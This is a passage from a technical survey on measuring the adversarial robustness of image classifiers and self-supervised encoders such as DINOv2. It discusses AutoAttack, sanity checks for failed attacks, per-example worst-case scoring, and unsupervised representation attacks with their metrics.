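It runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The formula needs at least four classes, so a researcher testing a probe with two or three classes needs another loss, such as the plain difference $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss does not flatten out when the model is confident. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy under it was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

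The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, rather than the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves the image across it, and then moves the image part of the way back towards the original. AutoAttack again runs it for nine target classes. The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

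Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give the same output every time. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them and within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while a network published by Wang and Zhang in 2019 went from 66.9% to 26.93%. Wang and Zhang's network was 20 points ahead in the published figures but 17 points behind under AutoAttack.

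Even when every model faces the same attack, the choice of attack can determine how the models rank. The table shows Croce and Hein's accuracy results for three CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. Atzmon and colleagues' network is the one with vanishing gradients described above. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make its activations jump.

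| Attack | TRADES | Atzmon and colleagues' network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 55.28% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| APGD-DLR (targeted) | 53.10% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB (targeted) | 53.45% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 53.08% | 40.22% | 18.50% |

Atzmon and colleagues' network is 24 points more accurate than TRADES under APGD-CE but 13 points less accurate under all four attacks combined. The k-winners-take-all network ranks first under FAB, which does not lower its accuracy at all, but last on the combined score. Accuracy under the four attacks differs by up to 6 points on TRADES, 39 on Atzmon and colleagues' network and 59 on k-winners-take-all. When the results differ as widely as they do on the last two networks, at least one attack is failing badly on that model, and the others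 may be falling short too.

One MNIST network in the collection allows a rare direct check on AutoAttack. Its designers had certified 93.32% of the test images as robust, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. This is reassuring about AutoAttack, but a network trained to be certifiable may also be unusually easy to evaluate.

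Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It uses the same settings for every model, so it can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a specific model would find. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor, Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for a suitable combination of attack, loss and other components for each model. This automates part of the adaptation, but the search can only choose among components that its designers included.

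Models with random components may need a modified version of AutoAttack. In three of their nine tests on such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo their effect. They used the ordinary attacks in the other six tests, where the randomness had little influence. AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than the original papers reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

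### Checking whether an attack has failed

Some results show that an attack isn't working properly. For example, true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so if accuracy under attack rises, the attack is flawed. The checks below come mostly from Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues, and the logit check follows from Croce and Hein's experiment.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
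|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps, and try ten or more random starting points | Accuracy stays the same | The attack has not converged |
| Compare PGD with FGSM | PGD fools at least as many images | PGD is stuck in a poor region |
| Increase the budget | Accuracy falls clearly and never rises | The attack is flawed |
| Allow a very large budget, such as an $\ell_\infty$ change of half the brightness range | Accuracy is no better than guessing, since the attacker can turn every image grey | The attack is flawed or the gradients are masked |
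| Run a gradient-free attack, or reuse images that fool a similar model | These fool fewer images than the white-box attack does | The gradients are masked |
| Try 100,000 random perturbations of an image | They fool the model only where the gradient attack does too | The gradient attack is missing easy failures |
| Fix the model's random choices | The attack succeeds | Something other than randomness is stopping the attack |
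| Divide all logits by a constant | Accuracy stays the same | The loss is flat because the logits are too large |
| Attack a model with a known weakness | The attack succeeds | The code or the design of the attack is wrong |

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. Gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries, so one that stops after a few hundred queries may do worse than PGD even if the model's gradients are masked.

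In a comparison, both models need the same checks. If doubling the number of attack steps lowers model A's accuracy by 6 points and model B's by 0.2, the attack had not converged on A, and A's original score was at least 6 points too high. The original results alone would not have shown that the attack was further from converging on A than on B.

A model can pass these checks and still be much weaker than it looks. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises treating Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs as a sufficient test, because they don't cover every case of obfuscation. For example, in Croce and Hein's results, another of Wang and Zhang's networks kept 59.09% accuracy under APGD-CE and 64.22% under Square Attack. The white-box attack did better than the gradient-free one, as it should, but the four attacks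 combined reduced accuracy to 29.35%, so APGD-CE had overestimated the network's robustness by at least 29.7 points. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for individual images on which only the gradient-free attack fools the model. This is more sensitive than comparing averages but still offers no guarantee.

### Identical settings or the strongest attack for each model?

Using identical attack settings lets other people repeat the test and stops the researcher from favouring one model by attacking the other harder. But the best settings for one model can be poor for another, so identical settings can also favour one model.

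Sheatsley and colleagues measured how much the best attacks differ from model to model. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the optimiser and the random start, and recombined these into 576 attacks. For each attack, they plotted accuracy against perturbation budget and compared the curve with the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 achieved at each budget. The smaller the area between the two curves, the better the attack ranked. When budgets were measured in $\ell_2$ and computing time was ignored, the ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. Ten random attacks would have a median rank of around 288, so the best attacks on the ordinary model were worse than average on the adversarially trained one.

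Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and many of the $\ell_2$ attacks performed similarly on the ordinary model. The result also comes from small images of digits, but the choice of loss mattered on CIFAR-10 too. Attacks using cross-entropy beat those using the difference of logits ratio in 96% of comparisons on adversarially trained models, compared with about 51% on ordinary ones. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the adversarial training used cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's larger collection, however, the difference of logits ratio was the most reliable choice. A researcher who picks one loss in advance therefore can't assume that it suits both models.

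The solution is to make the set of attacks identical and let the most successful one differ from image to image. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks, including every setting the researcher tries, and let $a(x)$ be the altered image that attack $a$ produces from $x$. Over $n$ test images, the combined score that Carlini and colleagues recommend, also called the per-example worst case, is

$$U(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{F(a(x)) = y\}$$

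The minimum has to be inside the sum. Taking the lowest average accuracy instead can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose we run two attacks on ten images:

| | Images on which model A fails | Images on which model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Attack 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Accuracy under each attack | 60% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
| Per-example worst case | 40% | 50% |

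Model A is 10 points ahead under each attack alone, but 10 points behind when an example must survive both attacks to count. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-example worst case. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results for models without random components, combining the attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points for TRADES but by 2.2 points for one of Wang and Zhang's networks. The scoring method can therefore change which model ranks higher when the two are a point or two apart.

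If a model has random components, an attack may succeed once by luck, and repeating it many times will accumulate lucky successes. To account for this, Croce and Hein ran the model five times and, for each image, chose the attack that did best on average.

Researchers should also put the same effort into tuning the attacks on each model. They should try the same range of step sizes, losses and restarts on both, and spend similar time designing adaptive attacks for each. Where possible, they should also run attacks designed for one model on the other, because they may succeed there too. Any leftover computing time should again go to attacking the model that appears more robust. If the extra attacks reverse the ranking, the other model should get the same extra effort.

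### A dithering defence for DINOv2

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) protects a DINOv2 encoder by altering each image before encoding. Floyd–Steinberg dithering rounds every colour value to one of $K$ levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, which roughly preserves the average brightness of each small area. A Gaussian blur then smooths the resulting dots. Rounding has no useful gradient, so a plain PGD attack could fail on the protected encoder while succeeding on the unprotected one.

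One test used the smallest DINOv2 model with a linear head, PascalVOC photographs and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255. The strongest attack tested, SIA, averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives later processing. It reduced the unprotected system's accuracy from 94.89% to 0.39%. With a defense using three levels and a blur, accuracy fell only from 90.83% to 79.55%.

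These attacks did not account for the dithering, but Belousov and colleagues also tested one that does. At each step, it rounds the image to $K_{\text{attack}}$ levels with probability $p_q$ and treats the rounding as the identity function when computing the gradient, as in the simplest form of BPDA. They tried five values of $K_{\text{attack}}$ and two of $p_q$. The most successful combination lowered accuracy to 77.33%, and they conclude that the defence remains effective against an adaptive attacker.

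Belousov and colleagues did account for the dithering, but there are strong signs that their adaptive attack was weak. The attack resembles the defence most closely when it always rounds to three levels. With those settings it left 89.91% accuracy, less than a point below the accuracy without any attack and 10 points above the result of the attack that ignored the defence. An attack that accounts for the defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it. Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding restricts the gradients too much, and that on the unprotected model it raises accuracy under attack from 0.39% to 91.61%. Both results suggest that the attack is failing, which doesn't show that the defence works.

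Belousov and colleagues explain how the attack handles rounding, but they don't say whether it computes gradients through the blur, which is another reason to doubt its strength. A Gaussian blur is a fixed weighted average of nearby pixels, so its gradient is easy to compute exactly, and Tramèr and colleagues advise including such processing steps in the attack. Yet a blur without dithering kept 87.68% accuracy under the adaptive version of PGD, against 0% for the unprotected system under ordinary PGD, so the attack probably left the blur out.

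The reported worst-case accuracy of 77.33% also comes from a single combination, $K_{\text{attack}} = 12$ and $p_q = 0.5$, rather than from the worst combination for each image. Counting an image as a failure if any of the ten combinations fooled the system would give an equal or lower accuracy. All three basic attacks also use gradients, so the experiments include no gradient-free check.

A stronger test would apply both the dithering and the blur to compute the output, but use only the blur's gradient to choose the direction of each step. Dithering roughly preserves local averages, so a blurred dithered image should resemble a blurred original. The blur alone should therefore approximate the full defence better than the identity function does. Square Attack could run alongside this test, since it needs only the system's outputs.

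The same paper's comparison of encoder sizes needs similar care. Belousov and colleagues tested image retrieval with three levels of dithering and no blur, and measured mean average precision, which is higher when relevant images appear nearer the top of the results. Under SIA, the small, base and large DINOv2 models scored 72.03%, 82.76% and 88.85%. Without the defence, all three scored below 1.6%. The protected encoders may really become more robust with size, but SIA ignored the dithering in this experiment and may have missed more failures in the larger models.

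## How do you attack an encoder that has no classes?

PGD works by increasing a loss, which for a classifier compares the output with the correct label. An encoder outputs a vector, and there is no correct vector to compare it with. The attacker can instead compare two of the encoder's own outputs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska do this by replacing the classification loss with a distance $d$ between representations. Their attacks need no labels and no head, so a researcher can run them on any encoder whose weights are public.

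### Pushing away and pulling closer

Untargeted U-PGD (the U stands for "unsupervised") pushes an image's representation as far as possible from its clean value. In the notation used earlier for PGD, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(f(x^t), f(x)))\big)$$

Targeted U-PGD picks a second image $x'$ and pulls the representation of $x$ towards that of $x'$:

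$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(f(x^t), f(x')))\big)$$

Both attacks also clip every pixel to the valid range of brightness after each step.

The untargeted attack cannot start from the clean image. The distance there is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero and gradient steps would not change the image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore start from a random point within the budget. They also use a random start for the targeted attack, although it does not have this problem, because $x$ and $x'$ normally have different representations.

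The two-pixel example illustrates this if we treat the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ as a one-number representation. The clean image $(0.50, 0.36)$ has $s = -0.08$, and the budget is 0.03. From the random start $(0.52, 0.35)$, one step of size 0.02 followed by the projection gives $(0.53, 0.33)$, where $s = 0.07$. From $(0.48, 0.37)$, the same procedure gives $(0.47, 0.39)$, where $s = -0.23$. Both scores differ from the clean score by 0.15, the maximum within this budget. But a head that outputs "cat" for positive scores and "dog" otherwise changes its answer only in the first case. An untargeted attack can therefore move the representation as far as the budget allows without changing a particular head's answer.

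A third kind of attack maximises the pretraining loss. With SimCLR's loss, the attacker alters one copy of an image so that its representation moves away from that of the other copy and towards those of unrelated images. The attacker can also alter a whole batch of images together to maximise their joint loss. Such attacks are useful for adversarial training, and RoCL uses one. They are less suitable for comparing encoders pretrained with different methods, because the attack's objective would differ between encoders. SimCLR's loss also depends on the projector, which developers normally discard. Using a distance between representations gives the attack the same objective for every encoder.

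### Which distance, and which part of the output?

The most common ways to compare two representations are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The two measures can rank pairs by closeness differently unless all representations have length 1, in which case $\|u-v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$ and the rankings are the same.

Cosine similarity has its own weakness when all of an encoder's representations share a large common component. For example, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, with a similarity of $-1$. One encoder in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests, a variant of the contrastive method MoCo, seems to have this property. After five steps, its median similarity to the target was 0.98 under the targeted attack, and its median similarity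 to the clean image was 0.97 under the untargeted attack, so it looked like the easiest of seven encoders to attack by the first measure and the hardest by the second.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean representation $\mu$ of a set of training images before computing the cosine, so the attack minimises $\cos(f(x^t)-\mu,\, f(x)-\mu)$. Centring made the attack slightly stronger on all four encoders tested, measured by the accuracy of a linear head on ten ImageNet classes. The largest difference was on MAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, where centring lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%. On DINOv2, it lowered accuracy only from 0.4% to 0.2%. Centring therefore seems to matter more for interpreting similarities than for running the attack.

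Pulfer and colleagues' pseudocode starts from the clean image, where the gradient of the cosine is zero. Their attack clearly did change the image, so either their code adds noise or rounding errors made the first gradient nonzero. Anyone who reimplements the attack should add a random start.

The researcher also has to decide which output to attack. A vision transformer such as DINOv2 cuts the image into patches and outputs one vector for each, called a patch token, plus a class token that summarises the whole image. Pulfer and colleagues attacked each kind of token at each of the 12 layers of the smallest DINOv2 model. They limited the root-mean-square change to about 2.55 of the 255 brightness steps, and measured the damage with a linear classifier that was 96.3% accurate on clean images.

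| Attacked layer | Accuracy after attacking the class token | Accuracy after attacking the patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 89.8% | 72.6% |
| 8 | 64.1% | 9.8% |
| 11 | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 12 (last) | 7.5% | 0.1% |

The last two layers are clearly the best targets, but Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why attacks on the middle layers are weak. Attacking the last class token nearly reversed it, giving a similarity of $-0.8$ with its clean value. Attacking the last patch tokens moved the class token less, to $-0.3$, but damaged the classifier more. An attack on the class token alone would therefore have overestimated this system's robustness by at least 7.4 points. When comparing two transformers, a researcher should attack the class token, the patch tokens and both together, and keep the most damaging result for each image.

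### Putting distances on a common scale

Raw distances are not comparable across encoders because they depend on the scale of the output. Doubling every representation doubles every distance but leaves every image with the same nearest neighbour. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare how far an attack moves a representation with other distances in the same encoder.

Suppose an encoder outputs a single number and places four clean images at 0 (a cat), 4 (a dog), 10 (a car) and 12 (a lorry). An untargeted attack moves the cat to 3. We write $\hat{x}$ for the image after an untargeted attack and $\hat{x}^{\to x'}$ for the image after an attack that targets $x'$.

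- **Universal quantile:** the share of pairs of clean images that are no further apart than the attacked image is from its clean version, $\Pr_{u,v}[d(f(u),f(v)) \le d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))]$. The cat moved by 3. Only one of the six pairs, the car and the lorry, is that close together, so the quantile is 17%. A lower value means a more robust encoder.
- **Breakaway risk:** the probability that the attacked image is closer to some other random image than to its own clean version, $\Pr_{x,x'}[d(f(\hat{x}),f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))]$. The attacked cat is 3 from the clean cat but only 1 from the dog, so the risk for this image is one in three.
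- **Nearest-neighbour accuracy:** the share of attacked images whose closest clean image is their own. The attacked cat fails, because the dog is closer.

The other three measures use targeted attacks. Suppose the attack that pulls the cat towards the dog also reaches 3, and the attack that pulls the dog towards the cat reaches 2.

- **Relative quantile:** the remaining distance to the target divided by the original distance, $d(f(\hat{x}^{\to x'}),f(x'))\,/\,d(f(x),f(x'))$. It is a ratio and not a quantile, despite the name. For the cat it is 1/4, or 25%, and for the dog 2/4, or 50%. A higher value means a more robust encoder.
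- **Overlap risk:** the probability that the attacked $x'$ gets closer to the clean $x$ than the attacked $x$ is, $\Pr_{x,x'}[d(f(x),f(\hat{x}'^{\to x})) < d(f(x),f(\hat{x}^{\to x'}))]$. The attacked dog is 2 from the clean cat and the attacked cat is 3 from it, so this pair overlaps.
- **Adversarial margin:** the second distance in the overlap formula subtracted from the first, divided by $d(f(x),f(x'))$. Here it is $(2-3)/4 = -0.25$. A negative margin means that the pair overlaps.

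None of these values changes if we double every position. The example also shows why one measure isn't enough. The dog is so close to the cat that even a small movement confuses the two, although the cat's universal quantile of only 17% suggests robustness.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend breakaway risk against the possible objection that it is unfair when two images are almost identical. They argue that such pairs are rare in a varied dataset, and that an altered copy should still be closest to its original if people cannot tell the two apart.

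More seriously, the measures cancel out a scale only if all 2,048 of an encoder's numbers share it. Suppose we multiply just the first number by 1,000 and divide the matching weights of the linear head by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, but the first number now dominates every Euclidean distance, so all six measures can change. Two encoders that are equally good and equally vulnerable with a linear head can therefore get different scores.

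### Seven encoders, several winners

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared six self-supervised encoders based on ResNet-50 with a supervised ResNet-50, from which they took the vector just before the classification layer. The six were MoCo v2, which contrasts each image with a queue of earlier ones; a variant of MoCo v2 that adds negative examples with little recognisable content; SimCLR v2 (called SimCLR here); SimSiam, which uses no negative examples; PixPro, which compares individual pixels of two views of an image; and AMDIM, which maximises the information that two views share.

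They attacked 1,000 photographs from PASS, a dataset without people, using the Euclidean distance. The table shows results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, almost 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The quantiles and margins are medians. Arrows show whether lower (↓) or higher (↑) values are better.

| Encoder | Universal quantile, 5 steps ↓ | 10 steps ↓ | 50 steps ↓ | Relative quantile, 50 steps ↑ | Breakaway risk ↓ | Overlap risk ↓ | Adversarial margin ↑ |
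|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 98.70% | 99.90% | 99.90% | 27.42% | 0.120% | 92.48% | −18.57% |
| PixPro | 14.35% | 85.60% | 99.90% | 37.57% | 0.190% | 39.65% | 4.08% |
| AMDIM | 81.30% | 98.50% | 99.90% | 44.28% | 0.414% | 34.30% | 2.72% |
| SimCLR | 43.65% | 99.40% | 99.90% | 36.38% | 0.039% | 45.61% | 1.23% |
| SimSiam | 72.55% | 98.60% | 99.90% | 28.13% | 0.146% | 40.72% | 1.60% |
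| MoCo variant | 46.80% | 98.10% | 99.90% | 22.23% | 0.211% | 93.46% | −27.18% |
| MoCo v2 | 65.10% | 99.00% | 99.90% | 20.51% | 0.254% | 91.80% | −16.50% |

No encoder is best on every measure. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times SimCLR's. PixPro has the best margin. The supervised network has the second-lowest breakaway risk but the second-highest overlap risk. The encoders differ in how long they trained (100 epochs for SimSiam, 200 for MoCo v2 and 400 for PixPro), so the table does not isolate the effect of the pretraining method.

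The breakaway risks are small shares of a very large collection, so they can still represent many images. In a collection of a million, SimCLR's 0.039% would mean that 390 unrelated images are closer to the attacked image than its own clean version is. A single closer image is enough to make the nearest-neighbour match fail, and nearest-neighbour accuracy was at most 0.10% for all seven encoders.

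The models' ranking also depends on the choice of distance. After five steps of the targeted attack, AMDIM had the highest relative quantile of the seven models in Euclidean distance, at 80.8%. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured the same attacked images by the largest change in any single coordinate, AMDIM had the lowest, at 62.0%.

### Five steps are too few

The results for the untargeted attack depend heavily on the number of steps. After five steps, PixPro leads AMDIM by 67 points. After ten steps, the lead is 13 points, and SimCLR has dropped from second place to sixth. After fifty steps, every encoder has the same score, and the typical attacked image is further from its clean version than 99.9% of random image pairs are from each other.

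This is because each step changes a pixel by only 0.001, so five steps can move it by at most 0.005, while the random start can be anywhere between $-0.05$ and $0.05$. Moving a pixel from one end of that range to the other would take 100 steps. The five-step score therefore mostly reflects how an encoder responds to random noise followed by a small adversarial change.

Doubling the budget to 0.10 confirms that the attack had not converged. A good attack should do at least as well with a larger budget, but the five-step untargeted attack became weaker on three encoders: PixPro's score fell from 14.35% to 11.25%, SimSiam's from 72.55% to 65.65% and the MoCo variant's from 46.80% to 43.20%. The targeted attack became weaker on all seven encoders, even with fifty steps. A larger budget puts the random start further from the clean image on average, but the attack can still move only the same short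 distance from that start.

The five-step ranking is therefore not evidence about worst-case robustness. The fifty-step result does show that all seven encoders do very badly in the worst case at this budget, because each perturbed image can be checked and a stronger attack could only move the representations further. To find out which encoders are more robust, a researcher would need a smaller budget and enough steps for the attack to cross it.

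Overlap risk has a similar problem, since Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated it with only ten steps. Suppose the representations of two images, $x$ and $x'$, are a distance $D$ apart, and targeted attacks bring each within $0.45D$ of the other's clean representation. By the triangle inequality, the attacked $x$ is then at least $0.55D$ from the clean $x$, while the attacked $x'$ is at most $0.45D$ from it, so the pair overlaps. More generally, a pair must overlap whenever its two relative quantiles add up to less than 100%. After fifty steps, the median relative quantile was below 45% for every encoder, so AMDIM's overlap risk of 34.30% would probably be much higher with fifty steps, and its lead could disappear.

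The measures are more informative for encoders with some robustness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained three versions of MoCo v2 for ten more epochs on attacked images, using targeted U-PGD, untargeted U-PGD and an attack on the training loss. After fifty untargeted steps, the versions' universal quantiles were 75.35%, 30.35% and 3.40% respectively, against 99.90% for the original. This is strong evidence of an improvement against this attack, but the final values are uncertain because the first version's quantile was still rising steeply, from 0.00% after ten steps to 9.8% after thirty and 75.35% after fifty.

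### Cats that pass for dogs

An impersonation attack tests how well targeted U-PGD can fool a classifier the attacker can't see. Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear probe on each encoder and selected photographs of cats and dogs that the probe classified correctly. They paired each cat with a dog and altered each image until its representation was close to the other's, using only the encoder. The attack success rate is the share of altered images that fooled the probe, averaged over both directions.

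| Attack steps | MoCo v2 | Trained on targeted attacks | Trained on untargeted attacks | Trained on loss attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.20% | 18.91% | 15.67% | 15.20% |
| 10 | 62.78% | 60.15% | 56.27% | 54.59% |
| 50 | 76.43% | 76.22% | 71.79% | 71.89% |

After three attack steps, adversarial training seems to have roughly halved the success rate. After fifty steps, the gap between MoCo v2 and the version trained on loss attacks has shrunk from 19 points to less than 5, and the attack succeeds about as often on the version trained on targeted attacks as on the original. Adversarial training mainly slowed the attack down, which gives little protection against an attacker who can run more steps. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the images that fool the adversarially trained versions have more visible distortions, some of which resemble the target animal, so a person might notice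 them. That would help where people check the images, but the success rate does not measure it.

The number of steps also changes the ranking of the seven standard encoders by attack success rate. Attacks on AMDIM had the second-lowest success rate after three steps, at 23.2%, and the highest after fifty, at 91.0%. Attacks on MoCo v2 had the lowest after fifty.

These results are also hard to reconcile with overlap risk. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk of the seven and MoCo v2 one of the highest, the opposite of their order after fifty steps of impersonation. The conflict is clearer for MoCo v3, a transformer-based successor, because both tests used ten steps. Adversarial training reduced its overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but raised the success rate of impersonation attacks from 52.4% to at least 75.1%. The two tests used different photographs, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska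 suspect that the learning rate was too low for the adversarial training to work properly. Even so, a researcher worried about impersonation should test it directly rather than rely on overlap risk.

### Recent attacks on DINOv2

Image retrieval is a convenient test of an encoder alone, because it ranks images by the similarity of their representations and needs no head. Belousov and colleagues attacked the smallest DINOv2 model with 50 steps of PGD, using cosine similarity and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255. Mean average precision fell from 84.46% to 0.46%. Pulfer and colleagues found similar results for larger versions. On the easiest queries, precision fell from 82.1% to 0.6% for the smallest model and from 85.2% to 7.4% for the largest. The largest may be slightly more robust, but the attack may also have been further from converging on it, because the settings were the same for every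 model.

*Robustness Tokens* (2025) likewise calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable" to attacks that ignore the downstream task. Its attack lowers the cosine similarity and penalizes the mean squared change to the image. A penalty is a poor substitute for a fixed budget when comparing encoders, because the attack may make larger changes on one than on another. The attack in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) moves the representation and also disturbs the transformer's attention, which determines how much each part of the image influences the others. This could help where a distance attack gets stuck, but a ResNet has no attention to disturb, so comparing the two architectures would require other attacks as well.

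*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked synthetic-image detectors built on several encoders. Neither ordinary PGD nor the paper's own attack succeeded more than 62% of the time against the DINOv2 detector, which seems to contradict the other results. The paper attributes the lower success rate to the stability of DINOv2's features, but PGD reduced Belousov and colleagues' DINOv2 classifier to 0% accuracy, so the features are not stable in general. The detection task or a poorly converged attack could equally explain the result. *Backbone is All You Need* also found that PGD on the encoder's output features was less successful than an attack through an extra trained head. A failed distance attack is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is robust, even if the attacker has no access to the real head.

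### Measures for everyday edits

Some recent measures also compare representations without labels, but for ordinary edits instead of attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, apply an edit $P$, such as JPEG compression, at several strengths $k$ and scale every representation to length 1. They propose three measures of how much the representations vary:

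- The cosine measure is $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions of the image.
- The Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two versions. It always equals the square root of the cosine measure, so the two give the same ranking for any single image.
- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions, $\min_c \max_k \|f(P(x,k)) - c\|_2$.

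They prefer DivergenceRadius because it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the representations spread evenly around the sphere. For three points spaced evenly around a circle, the lowest cosine is $-0.5$, so the cosine measure is only 0.75, but DivergenceRadius is 1.

Liu and colleagues compared DINOv2 with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, using models of the same size and architecture. Which encoder had the smaller average radius depended on the edit. On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2's radius was 0.038 under JPEG compression, against CLIP's 0.084, but 0.146 under defocus blur, against CLIP's 0.108. Scaling representations to length 1 also doesn't remove a component they all share. If all of an encoder's representations point in similar directions, its radius will be small for every edit, even if the edits make it easy to mistake one image for another. Universal quantiles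 would correct for this because they compare each change with the distances between different images.

These measures take a maximum over only a few strengths of the chosen edit, so they are not general worst-case tests. Liu and colleagues used five evenly spaced strengths because adding more barely changed the result. Five are enough because each edit has a single adjustable setting. An adversarial attack can change 150,528 values independently, so a few samples would not come close to the worst case.

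*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses "worst-case" in a similarly narrow sense. It reports that DINOv2 remains resilient under the most damaging of a fixed set of geometric masks laid over the image. This is compatible with DINOv2's collapse under gradient attacks, which search for a perturbation designed for each image. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces DINOv2's successor, reports the best robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions among the models it compares. For the reasons given earlier, this doesn't indicate how DINOv3 would perform under U-PGD.

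## Does the verdict on an encoder hold for the systems built on it?

A representation attack tests an encoder alone, but users depend on the classifier or depth estimator built on it. That system can be fragile even if the encoder resists representation attacks, because an attack on the system's final output may find perturbations that a representation attack misses. Fine-tuning can also change the encoder so much that earlier test results no longer apply.

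### Attacking the representation and attacking the task

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same systems. They trained linear heads for classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation on a frozen DINO transformer and two sizes of frozen DINOv2. They also tried SimCLR and SimSiam, but those representations were too poor for segmentation or depth. The representation attack is untargeted and maximises the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked representations, using the class token for classification and the patch tokens for the other two tasks. The task attacks maximise the error of the encoder and head together. All the attacks start from a random point within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and take 20 steps of 2/255, enough to cross the whole budget.

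They also tested a version of the DINO encoder trained with DeACL (Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning), a method that makes an existing encoder more robust without labels. DeACL trains a copy $f_R$ of the pretrained encoder $f$ to minimise

$$L(f_R,f) = d(f_R(x),f(x)) + \gamma\, d(f_R(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),f_R(x))$$

where $d$ is small when two representations point in similar directions, and $\gamma = 2$. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on clean images, so that the representations stay useful. The second pulls the representation of an attacked image $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ back towards that of the clean one.

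Descriptions of DeACL differ on which encoder is attacked to produce the adversarial images. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe attacks on the original encoder, while *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Tang and Cao, 2024) describes attacks on the copy during training. Attacks on the original might miss weaknesses that the copy develops, so anyone comparing two "DeACL" encoders should check which version each used.

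The table shows classification accuracy.

| Images | Encoder | No attack | Representation attack | Task attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DINO | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DINO with DeACL | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DINO | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DINO with DeACL | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL10 | DINO | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| STL10 | DINO with DeACL | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| STL10 | DINOv2, base size | 99% | 20% | 0% |

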